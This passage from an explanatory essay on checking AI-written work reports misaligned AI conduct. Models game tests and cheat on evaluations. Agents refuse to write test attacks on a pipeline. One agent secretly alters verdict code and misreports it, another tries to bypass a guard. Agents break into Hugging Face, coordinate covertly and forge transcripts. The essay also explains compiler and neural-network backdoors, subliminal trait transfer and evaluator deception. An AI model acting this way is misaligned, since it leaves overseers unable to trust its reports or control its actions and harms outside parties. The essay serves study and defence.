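| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

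Roth and colleagues consider the second column of figures the most realistic, because a user can ask for honest work but can't name a loophole that nobody has discovered. The first column is harder to interpret. The notice in the folder, as printed in the paper, describes the contents and forbids nothing, so an agent might reasonably have looked. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 wrote in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. Even an explicit ban can be ambiguous. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, but after running the files there, it reasoned that this might not count as reading them.

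The figures are lower bounds for gaming in general, because the software logs only access to the planted files. The models also opened these files more often on harder tasks, which matches the finding in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) that frontier coding models tend to obtain the answers to hard problems instead of deriving them.

A model's rate of gaming depends on the test, however. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the five models on two other benchmarks. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the task's description, so a model can pass only by violating the description, and all four did so on 78 to 100% of tasks. In EvilGenie, the same models gamed at most 2%. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found similar variation within one experiment. It gave 17 models 38 research tasks each, with instructions to reach a pass mark and no mention of cheating.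 The models gamed the evaluation in 105 of the 646 combinations of model and task, or 16%, but the rate was 30.5% for tasks that resembled a research pipeline and 2.9% for more specific tasks.

The measured rate of gaming also depends on the denominator. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts gamed solutions as a share of those that pass the visible tests, since a model too weak to pass any test would otherwise look perfectly honest. This figure is also more useful to a user, because it estimates the chance that an accepted program is gamed. *SpecBench* (2026) instead measures gaming as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests, which avoids judging individual solutions.

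Gaming can also spoil measurements of what a model can do. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task rules out. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

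| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

All three rows use the same runs. Counting cheating attempts as failures probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes overstates it. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors.

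### A pipeline that assumes the agents will cheat

Philipp, whose checkers for unsatisfiability proofs came up earlier, designed the pipeline behind them on the assumption that any agent may be wrong or game its objective. AI agents, nearly all of them copies of Claude Opus 5.5, write every theory, proof and program. A person decides what to build and reviews the specifications, but does not read the proofs or code.

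Each specification is first written in Isabelle, a proof assistant. After a person and several reviewing agents have examined it, the pipeline freezes it, and software blocks the implementing agents from editing it. An agent that finds a specification unworkable can submit evidence that it is. Agents then produce two checkers for nearly every certificate format. Isabelle's code generator produces one, and the other is a faster Rust program that agents verify with Verus. The two depend on different compilers and proof tools, so a single bug is unlikely to affect both.

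Verus relies on the solver z3, which has given wrong answers. Philipp's agents therefore extended z3 to write a certificate for each answer, and the pipeline rejects any answer without one. The pipeline accepted all 3,726 answers needed to verify the three Rust checkers and 17 example programs.

Philipp does not count an agent's evidence about its own work. Before the pipeline adopts anything, a separate agent rebuilds it from a clean state and repeats every test. Deng (2026), in *Goal-Autopilot*, tests a similar rule that lets an agent declare a task finished only if the checks in its plan have run and passed. Deng's system falsely claimed success in 0.95% of 1,050 runs, compared with 8.10% and 25.05% for two other designs on the same tasks. But it sometimes stops without claiming success when the work is correct. The remaining false claims came from model-written plans whose checks did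 not cover the whole goal.

The last component is a list of everything that people using the pipeline still have to trust. It includes Isabelle's kernel, the compilers, the part of Verus that translates Rust, several file-reading programs, the code that prints verdicts, the tools that enforce the rules, and the specifications. A person has to review about 2,500 lines of Isabelle and a similar amount of matching Verus text, compared with more than 130,000 lines that agents wrote and nobody read.

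Early on, four of six independent reviews found faults in the formal account of how Verus turns programs into queries for z3, although the agents' own validator had reported full success every time. In the last of the four, a reviewer wrote a file that two components read differently, and the pipeline certified a false claim.

### What the planted defects got past

Philipp then attacked the pipeline with planted defects. Agents were meant to devise the attacks, but their safety training made them refuse or stop, so Philipp used a fixed catalogue instead. One agent had already changed the code that prints the verdict but reported that it had created nothing.

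| Planted defect | Tried | Accepted at first | Accepted after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False proof that a formula is unsatisfiable | 5 | 0 | none needed |
| Mismatch between a program and the question sent to z3 | 39 | 0 | none needed |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden assumption or similar bypass | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that cannot fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

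The verified checkers stopped every false proof, and the validator stopped every mismatch. The six leaks were all in the surrounding process. Frozen files were protected from editing tools but not from the command line. The tool that searches for hidden assumptions skipped some kinds of file and missed text split across two lines. Nothing detected empty tests or required anyone to run the validator. Nothing prevented changes to the code that prints the verdict either, so a rejected proof could still be reported as verified.

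Philipp's fixes stop everything in the catalogue, but they were written for that catalogue, so this is weaker evidence than the final column suggests. Two new variants of the verdict attack got past the first repair. The guards also all run under the same computer account as the agents, so an agent that wanted to disable them could. The agent in charge of the pipeline had no such aim, but when a guard blocked the deletion of a leftover file branch, it tried to get round the guard with a command the guard didn't cover, and a separate permission system stopped it.

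Philipp found defects in existing tools that selection could exploit if a pipeline trusted those tools. The proof checker drat-trim reads numbers with a leading zero in base eight, so it takes −010 for −8 and can accept a proof that a solvable problem has no solution. Sundance, a new solver, ignores commands that withdraw an assertion. If x = 1 is asserted and withdrawn, and x = 2 is then asserted, Sundance reports a contradiction and supplies a proof. Philipp's verified checker accepts the proof, which is valid but for a different problem. A checker therefore has to read the original problem for itself, as Philipp's checkers for z3's certificates do. By 21 November, the maintainers of clasp, another solver, had fixed both of its reported defects, and z3's maintainers had fixed two of three.

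Philipp suggests using the pipeline as a reward for training coding agents, because they could not game it through the solver. That seems true of the solver and any other component with a soundness proof, barring bugs in the underlying kernels, such as the one in Lean's. But training would reward whatever gets past the remaining parts: ordinary tests, rule-enforcing scripts and specifications. Agents can repair the scripts, so moving them out of the agents' reach would help a good deal.

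The specifications are harder to protect, because an agent can exploit a gap in one without editing it. The frozen specification for the unsatisfiability checker requires only that any formula the checker accepts be unsatisfiable. A checker that secretly rejects valid proofs whenever some trigger appears would satisfy it, and so would one that copies its input to a second destination. Philipp didn't build either, but no gate in the pipeline checks for them, and only a person reading the specification could notice that it permits both.

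## Properties that inspecting the output does not reveal

A careful enough reader could notice the gaps in Philipp's specification, but even a complete and careful reading can't reveal some other properties, because the artifact doesn't contain information about them.

### Clean source code and a corrupted compiler

A compiler, itself a program, translates the source code that people write into a binary, the machine instructions that the computer runs. Reviewers and most verification tools work on the source code. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed that a binary can contain a backdoor that does not appear in any source file.

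His method works because programmers usually write a C compiler in C and compile each new version with the previous one. The lecture gives a harmless example using `\v`, which in C stands for the vertical tab, a control character whose number is 11. To add this code to a compiler, someone writes 11 into its source once and compiles it. The new binary handles `\v` correctly, so from then on the source can define `\v` as `\v`. The number is no longer in the source, but every later binary gets it from the binary that compiled it.

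A backdoor can survive in the same way. Thompson altered a compiler to recognise two programs. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a password Thompson knew as well as the user's own. When it compiled the compiler, it added both alterations to the new binary. After installing the altered binary, Thompson could restore the original source, and anyone who recompiled it with that binary would get another corrupted compiler. According to Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Thompson tried this on an experimental victim, who noticed nothing even after disassembling the binaries (turning them back into readable instructions), because the compiler had rigged the disassembler too.

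A proof that the login program's source accepts only the right password would be valid here, and the computer would still let Thompson in.

Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) describes a test for this attack. To run it, a user needs a compiler's source S, a suspect binary A that supposedly came from compiling S with A itself, and a second compiler T from somewhere else.

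1. Compile S with T. Call the result B.
2. Compile S with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

Suppose A is a compiler's executable, S is its source code, and T is a second compiler. Compiling S with T produces B, and compiling S with B produces C. B will not match A even if nobody has tampered with anything, because T translates programs in its own way. But if A is a faithful translation of S, then A and B do the same thing with any input. Compiling S with A produces A, so compiling S with B must also produce A, and C will match it. If A contains Thompson's alterations and T doesn't, C will lack them and will not match A.

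T can be slow and can have bugs or even a backdoor, as long as it compiles S correctly and doesn't insert the same alteration as A. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways without knowing which second compiler the user will pick. That protection is weaker if the same AI agents wrote or maintained both. A mismatch can also have a harmless cause, such as a compiler writing the current time into its binaries, so the test can reject unaltered compilers. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation gives a formal proof that the test works, and his slides for *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) list demonstrations on a small C compiler, a Lisp compiler and the widely used GCC.

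A match shows that the binary corresponds to the source. The source could still contain something malicious, but a reader has a chance of finding it.

Evron (2009), in a mailing-list thread about the dissertation, pointed out that the problem doesn't stop at compilers and that people eventually have to take something on faith. Thompson had made much the same point, noting that he could have chosen an assembler or processor microcode instead. Wheeler replied that the word "compiler" can cover such components too. In practice, the user runs the second compiler on a different operating system and make of machine, so that an attacker has to corrupt those as well. The user always has to trust something, but can make it harder to attack.

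### A backdoor in a trained network

When the artifact is itself a neural network, there is no source code to read. A user who asks an agent or a company to train a classifier receives a file of weights, and can test the classifier and look at every weight.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a network that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make tiny changes to any application, such as altering the last digits of the amount, so that the network approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

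The paper proves two main theorems about whether the bank could find out. Both concern detectors that run in polynomial time.

- **With query access**, the bank can submit inputs and see the outputs. For every training procedure, there is a backdoored version that no such detector can tell from the honest one. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored network and the original differ. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most of modern cryptography needs that assumption too.
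- **With full access**, the bank also sees the architecture, the weights and the training data. It still can't tell a backdoored network from an honest one. This theorem covers one particular training method, which produces networks with a single hidden layer. It assumes that certain lattice problems, such as finding short vectors in a grid with very many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers rests on the same kind of assumption. A similar result for another type of one-layer network assumes that a different problem, planted clique, is hard.

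A general detector for these backdoors would therefore break the corresponding assumption. More tests usually lower the miss rate for an ordinary program, but for these backdoors it stays close to 100% however many tests the bank can feasibly run.

The theorems do not show that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a language model, or that the full-access version would work in one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the full-access result to networks of any depth, provided that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and the later layers meet some technical conditions. The backdoor is a list of numbers that the trainer can add to any input to get a quite different input with almost the same output.

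Even a detector with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish these networks from honest ones, because honest networks of this type have such lists too. Finding one from the weights would take an infeasible amount of computation, but the dishonest trainer knows one in advance, and the weights do not show what the trainer knows. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, with the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, someone without the key can efficiently find more powerful adversarial inputs than the key provides.

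*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a result in the other direction for attackers whose secret rule enters training only through the labels of planted examples. A training procedure that installs such a rule has learned it from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it.

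Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this, since no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender. But the defender needs labelled examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which the weights don't provide. The argument also doesn't apply to an attacker who controls the random numbers used in training or edits the weights directly, as in the 2022 paper.

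A few extra rounds of training on the finished network may not remove a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can convert any network into one that such training leaves unchanged. Cryptographic methods can prove that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, since the full-access backdoors tamper only with those. This approach works if the customer chooses the procedure and only rents computing power. It is much harder if the company also supplies the expertise.

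Sometimes a user can remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody has seen. They start from an old technique for faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and uses the program to compute x + u, y − u, and the sum of those two answers. The u cancels out, so if all three answers are right, the result is x + y. That happens about 61% of the time (0.85³), even if the program always gets x + y wrong when computing it directly. With 101 repetitions, the most common result is correct about 99% of the time.

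To apply this to trained networks, the 2024 paper has to assume something about the right answers, for example that they lie close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, though it needs no assumptions about the network. This assumption about the answers might be reasonable for some prediction tasks, but nobody has shown that anything like it holds for the tasks people give to language models.

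### Proofs about networks need an understanding of them

A proof could in principle show how a network behaves on every input, as Z3 did for some of the steel-mill controllers. This is difficult because a network has no readable structure from which to build a short proof.

For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This proves each network's exact accuracy (99.92% on average) without anyone having to understand how the network works. With ten numbers, there would be more than 10¹⁸ inputs, too many to try in practice.

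Gross and colleagues examined the weights to work out how the networks do the task. A transformer assigns an amount of attention to each part of its input. These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as they would give the number one below it, then copy whatever they attend to. Given 12, 50, 7 and 49, for example, a network would give 50 about 77% of its attention and 49 nearly all the rest, so it would answer 50.

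A proof can use this to cover many inputs at once, but it has to assume the worst case for any part of the network it doesn't explain. The table shows some of the 102 proof strategies and the average accuracy each could guarantee.

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| The division of the network into three separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
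| Also how attention depends on the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |
| A crude approximation of one minor path | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because the shorter proofs have to replace more of the network with simplified descriptions, which are imperfect. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave less of the network unexplained, and at a given length, better descriptions gave higher guarantees. Gross and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that the length and strength of a proof can measure how well someone understands a network.

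Gross and colleagues also found an obstacle to proving guarantees about larger networks. When they simplified several matrices that the network multiplies together, each error was small, but the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. The problem would presumably be much worse in a real language model with dozens of layers. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to add up.

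Work since then has extended the method only a little. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied it to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. The proofs ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Two earlier papers had given conflicting explanations of how such networks work, and neither explanation alone led to a useful guarantee. A failed proof can therefore show that an explanation is missing something.

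People had to write those proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to derive them automatically from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal activity down into simpler features. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, this gave meaningful bounds for single layers of one type, but the errors were too large for a meaningful bound on the whole model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) used formal verification to bound the gap between such auxiliary networks and the model they describe when someone replaces words with synonyms. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the gap grew in the later layers, and the verifier can't yet handle a complete model. Training an auxiliary network with verification in mind cut the verified gap at one layer by about 90%.

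Researchers still struggle to fully understand even very small networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, built *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with at most 1,408 parameters, each of which does a simple task. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, but could explain only part of it.

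ARC also designed a network for that task by hand, with a few more neurons, and it is 99% accurate. A few lines of ordinary code would do the task perfectly, and someone could prove them correct. So when a user has the choice, it's much safer to ask a model for a program than for a trained network.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model's outputs may be used to train another model. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that such data can transmit a trait unrelated to its content.

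"Subliminal Learning" describes an experiment with two copies of GPT-4.1 nano. The researchers told one copy, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. A program discarded every answer that wasn't a short list of numbers with at most three digits each. The researchers then trained the second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Lists from a teacher without the owl instruction did not have this effect.

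The trait can be harmful. In another experiment, the teacher was a model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its number lists. The student still gave malicious answers to nearly 10% of a set of open-ended questions, compared with none for the original model and under 1% for students trained on other number lists. The effect also appeared when the student trained on worked solutions to maths problems, after filters removed wrong and suspicious ones.

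Inspecting the data fails here because whether it transmits the trait depends on which model is trained on it. Cloud and colleagues could not detect the trait by reading through the data themselves or by having models classify it. The same lists had little or no effect when the teacher and student were built from different base models. For example, the preference did not transfer from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher to a Qwen2.5-7B student.

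A theorem in the paper helps to explain this condition. Suppose the teacher differs from the base model by a small change in its weights, Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how each output on the training inputs responds to a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ. A student that starts from the same base and takes a small training step towards the teacher's outputs will change its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. Comparing that direction with the teacher's own change gives

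Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

so the student moves towards the teacher or stays level, whatever the training inputs are about. If the student starts from a different base, it has a different matrix, and the product can be negative. This covers one small step on numerical outputs, so it's only a partial explanation of what happens when a model trains on thousands of pieces of text.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect and found that it is fragile. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced it to a few positions in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written different text. When training ignored those positions, most of the transfer disappeared, and small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts were usually enough to suppress it. But using a different base model may not always be enough protection. *Subliminal Effects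 in Your Data* (2026) describes a way to select examples from ordinary datasets so that training on them produces an unrelated behaviour. The selected data also had this effect on models with other architectures.

Someone training on generated data can reduce the risk by choosing a student with a different base model from the teacher's and by recording which model wrote what, but not by filtering the content more strictly. They can also examine the teacher before using its data, or test the student afterwards, though testing only finds traits that the tests cover.

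### Outcomes arranged for the evaluator

People often judge an output by its effects, which they may see only through instruments. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from ARC (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), gives the example of an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault by operating a very large number of locks, doors and robotic arms. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another part searches for a sequence whose predicted pictures lead people to conclude that the diamond is safe.

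People can check a system that guards a diamond by looking at camera pictures, as long as they can follow the system's actions. If the system considers much more complicated actions, its search could find a sequence after which thieves have taken the diamond but a screen in front of the lens shows a picture of it. People judge only from the pictures, which are the same whether or not the diamond is there, so they will miss every fault of this kind, however closely they look.

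Philipp's planted changes to the code that prints the verdict were a small version of this.

Adding cameras helps, because a deception must then work on all of them. But the system is searching for anything that passes, so each new camera removes the easier deceptions and leaves the more thorough ones. At some point people would have to rely on information that is only inside the system. The predictor probably has to represent the thieves and the screen in some form to predict the pictures correctly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore ask whether one could train an additional component, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" from the predictor's internal state.

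The natural method is to train the reporter on cases where people know the answer. The report describes two reporters that would do equally well on those cases. One honestly translates what the predictor represents, and the other answers with what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people, and in those cases people can't supply the right answer to train on. The report considers many ways to favour the honest reporter and, for each one, finds a possible scenario in which it fails.

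These failures are constructed worst cases. They show that a good score on checkable questions cannot establish whether a reporter is honest, but not that ordinary training would produce a dishonest one. A user can partly avoid the problem by allowing only actions with predictable effects, as Hu and colleagues' mediator does with disk commands, or by keeping one measurement that the system cannot influence, such as an unannounced visit to the vault. When neither is possible, the main alternative is evidence about the system's internal computations.

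The camera problem arises for a plan, a medical treatment or a company's strategy, because each is only a means to something else. A Lean proof does not have this problem, because the checker reads the whole proof.

### Outputs that are harmful only in combination

All the checkers described so far evaluate one artifact at a time. Suppose an agent writes salary statistics for managers, and a rule says that no figure may cover fewer than ten people. The agent tells one manager that the average monthly salary in a team of 12 is 4,150 euros. It tells another that the average for the 11 members other than Ana is 4,000 euros. Both reports satisfy the rule, but anyone who has both can calculate Ana's monthly salary: 12 × 4,150 − 11 × 4,000 = 5,800 euros.

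The problem arises only when the two reports are combined, so reading each one more carefully would not find it. The check has to cover the whole set. In this example, a program can keep every released figure and treat each one as an equation in 12 unknown salaries. Before releasing a new figure, it uses linear algebra to test whether the old and new equations would together determine anyone's salary. It would release the first report and block the second.

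Testing the whole set at once also avoids checking every combination of outputs separately, which would be impractical because 1,000 outputs contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The test needs a rule for the whole set, which is easy to state for salaries and hard to state for most other harms. It also can't account for what readers already know. If Ana's colleague Ben knows his own salary, he can work out hers from a figure that reveals the sum of the two.

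Similar problems occur in software. Suppose one agent adds a page that lists customer records without asking for a password, which is safe because only computers inside the company can reach it. On the same day, another agent makes the company's internal pages available from outside so that staff can work from home, which is safe as long as every internal page asks for a password. If different people review the two changes, and each set of tests runs on a copy of the code without the other change, both will pass. To catch the security hole, the company has to test the merged version against a requirement for the whole system, such as that nobody outside can read a customer record without logging in.

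Checks on an agent's actions need a record of its earlier actions. If a contract limits total spending to 2,000 euros but the checker applies that limit to each payment separately, two payments of 1,500 euros will pass. The checker has to keep a running total that includes payments by every copy of the agent. That record belongs to the trusted base, because deleting an entry could let through a payment that the checker should block.

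Sometimes nobody has the complete record. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, split harmful tasks between two models. A capable model, trained to refuse harmful requests, handled the difficult but innocent parts, and a weaker model that refused less did the rest. In one experiment, the two together produced code with a requested security flaw 43% of the time, while neither did so more than 3% of the time alone. Newer models would give different figures, but the capable model's provider would still see only innocent requests. Sharing records between providers would help, but it would considerably reduce users' privacy. The remaining option is to check the assembled result, for example by scanning the finished code before it runs.

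## What can be learned about the generator itself

When nobody can check an output well enough, people have to rely on evidence about whatever produced it. Aviation had a rule for this long before language models. Aircraft software developers normally follow a standard called DO-178C, and a companion document, DO-330, covers their tools. If a tool replaces or shortens a required step "without its output being verified", the developer has to qualify it, which means collecting enough evidence about the tool for the certifying authority to accept its results on a particular aircraft system.

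### When a tool needs qualification

The table applies the rule to three kinds of tool. It follows the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informal guide from an industry group.

| Tool | Could it put an error into the software? | Does anyone verify its output? | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compiler on a typical project | Yes | Yes, by testing the compiled program | Nothing |
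| A program that turns diagrams into source code for the most critical software | Yes | No | 76 objectives (level TQL-1) |
| A program that looks for errors | No, but it could miss one | No | Usually 14 objectives (level TQL-5) |

If a language model writes source code from written requirements and people verify the code against those requirements, the developer doesn't have to show anything about the model, however often it fails. The same is true of the compiler. If nobody verifies the code, the developer does have to provide evidence about the model, as with the diagram program.

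A model that only reviews code would belong in the last row. At TQL-5 a developer doesn't have to document how anyone built the tool, which the Forum calls "a full black box approach". The same opaque model would face much lighter requirements as a reviewer than as an author, because a reviewer can't introduce errors. Those requirements suit a program that applies one fixed rule, but they seem too lenient for a model that shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the code.

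According to a second paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, the rule also covers the tools used to build or verify the tool, at every level except TQL-5. For a language model, that would include the programs that filtered its training data and the models that scored its answers during training, unless someone verified their output.

ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, has a similar rule. According to Rapita Systems, a company that sells software testing tools, the rule in both standards applies when a tool automates or replaces manual work and nobody manually reviews its output. ISO 26262 also takes partial checks into account, since the evidence a tool needs depends on how likely the other steps in the process are to prevent or catch its errors.

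It's hard to see how a language model could meet the 76 objectives of TQL-1. Roughly, the developer must write down what the tool should do, design and code it accordingly, and trace each part of the code back to a requirement. A language model's weights come from training, and nobody can identify which ones implement a given requirement. The available substitutes are the model's record on past tasks, the text it writes while it works, and whatever researchers can learn from its internals.

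### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model has completed *n* tasks without a failure. If its defect rate is d and the tasks are independent, the chance of a record that clean is (1 − d)ⁿ. The highest defect rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a record is the solution of

(1 − d)ⁿ = 0.05

After n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the defect rate d satisfies n · ln(1 − d) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small d, ln(1 − d) is close to −d, so the bound is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials it is about 1%, because a model with a higher defect rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300. A single failure in the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

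The method requires no knowledge of the model, which makes it attractive for opaque models, but it can't establish very low failure rates. For faults that could bring down an airliner, the usual target is about one per billion flight hours. Showing that a system meets this target would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

The bound also depends on how many failures the checker misses. If it misses a share m, a trial reveals a failure with probability d(1 − m), so the bound becomes 3/(n(1 − m)). With the weak tests that miss 80% of wrong programs, 300 clean trials show only that d is below 5%.

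Repeated trials can also provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. Rewording each of 300 tasks ten ways gives 3,000 trials, but if the model handles all ten versions of a task the same way, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 1%, not 0.1%.

The bound applies only to the mix of tasks in the trials. Suppose 99% of the tasks are ordinary ones that the model always does properly, and 1% are impossible as specified. If the model cheats on a fifth of the impossible tasks, its defect rate is 0.2%, and it has a 55% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. The 1% bound is correct for this mix. But if a customer uses the model for work in which half of the tasks are impossible, the defect rate is 10%, although the model is the same.

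An update to the model is a more serious problem, because the record describes the earlier version. For aircraft tools, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls for the developer to analyse the impact of any change to a qualified tool or its environment. In conventional software, an engineer can often show that a change to one part does not affect the others. But further training can adjust weights throughout a language model and change its behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training.

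### Training on flawed code

Betley and colleagues (2025) found an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained existing models further on coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

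Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. The second control matters more, because a security scanner would flag both that code and the code that produced the effect. The wider change must therefore have depended on the setting in which the code appeared, and someone who had inspected only the code could not have predicted which model would develop it.

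A company that retested only such a model's coding ability would miss the change, and even a test of general behaviour may not be enough. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then tried to repair the damage by training them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. This substantially reduced harmful answers to the standard questions. But some harmful answers came back when a coding instruction preceded the same questions, making the prompts resemble the insecure training data. Results were similar with DeepSeek-V3.1.

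Even with the coding instruction, harmful answers were infrequent, so a tester also needs many samples. The researchers drew 100 answers per question. If 1% of a model's answers to a question are harmful, a set of 100 samples has a 37% chance of containing no harmful answers.

### What the Hugging Face agents wrote

A model's track record shows how often it fails, but an agent's reasoning trace may also show why. The largest test of this so far followed an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days that two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning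 traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a target program through one specified vulnerability and bring back a secret string, the flag. An estimated 30 to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the specified way, which the test's developers didn't intend. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but some noticed that they could leave messages for each other in the store they installed software from. About 1,200 eventually used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

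Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could already produce the right answer to every task. Their traces show that they went on because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not captured in the intended way, and they hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face. OpenAI had implemented no such check. Anyone who saw only the commands, and not the traces, would probably conclude that the agents were stealing the answers.

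The investigators had AI agents label the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave in their traces. Most gave several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Scorer's source code, information about it or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts, from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
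| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The traces, unlike the commands, also help to distinguish a misunderstanding from a knowing violation. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded it was an intended part of the task. One agent continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

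Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. These were far from 533 independent trials, and testing the same model 533 times in isolation would have revealed little about how it behaves in a group.

These records can be falsified. To fool the scorer, the agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained these substitutions. All the ones the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a thorough forgery would be harder to notice. Relying on the transcripts therefore also means trusting the system that records them.

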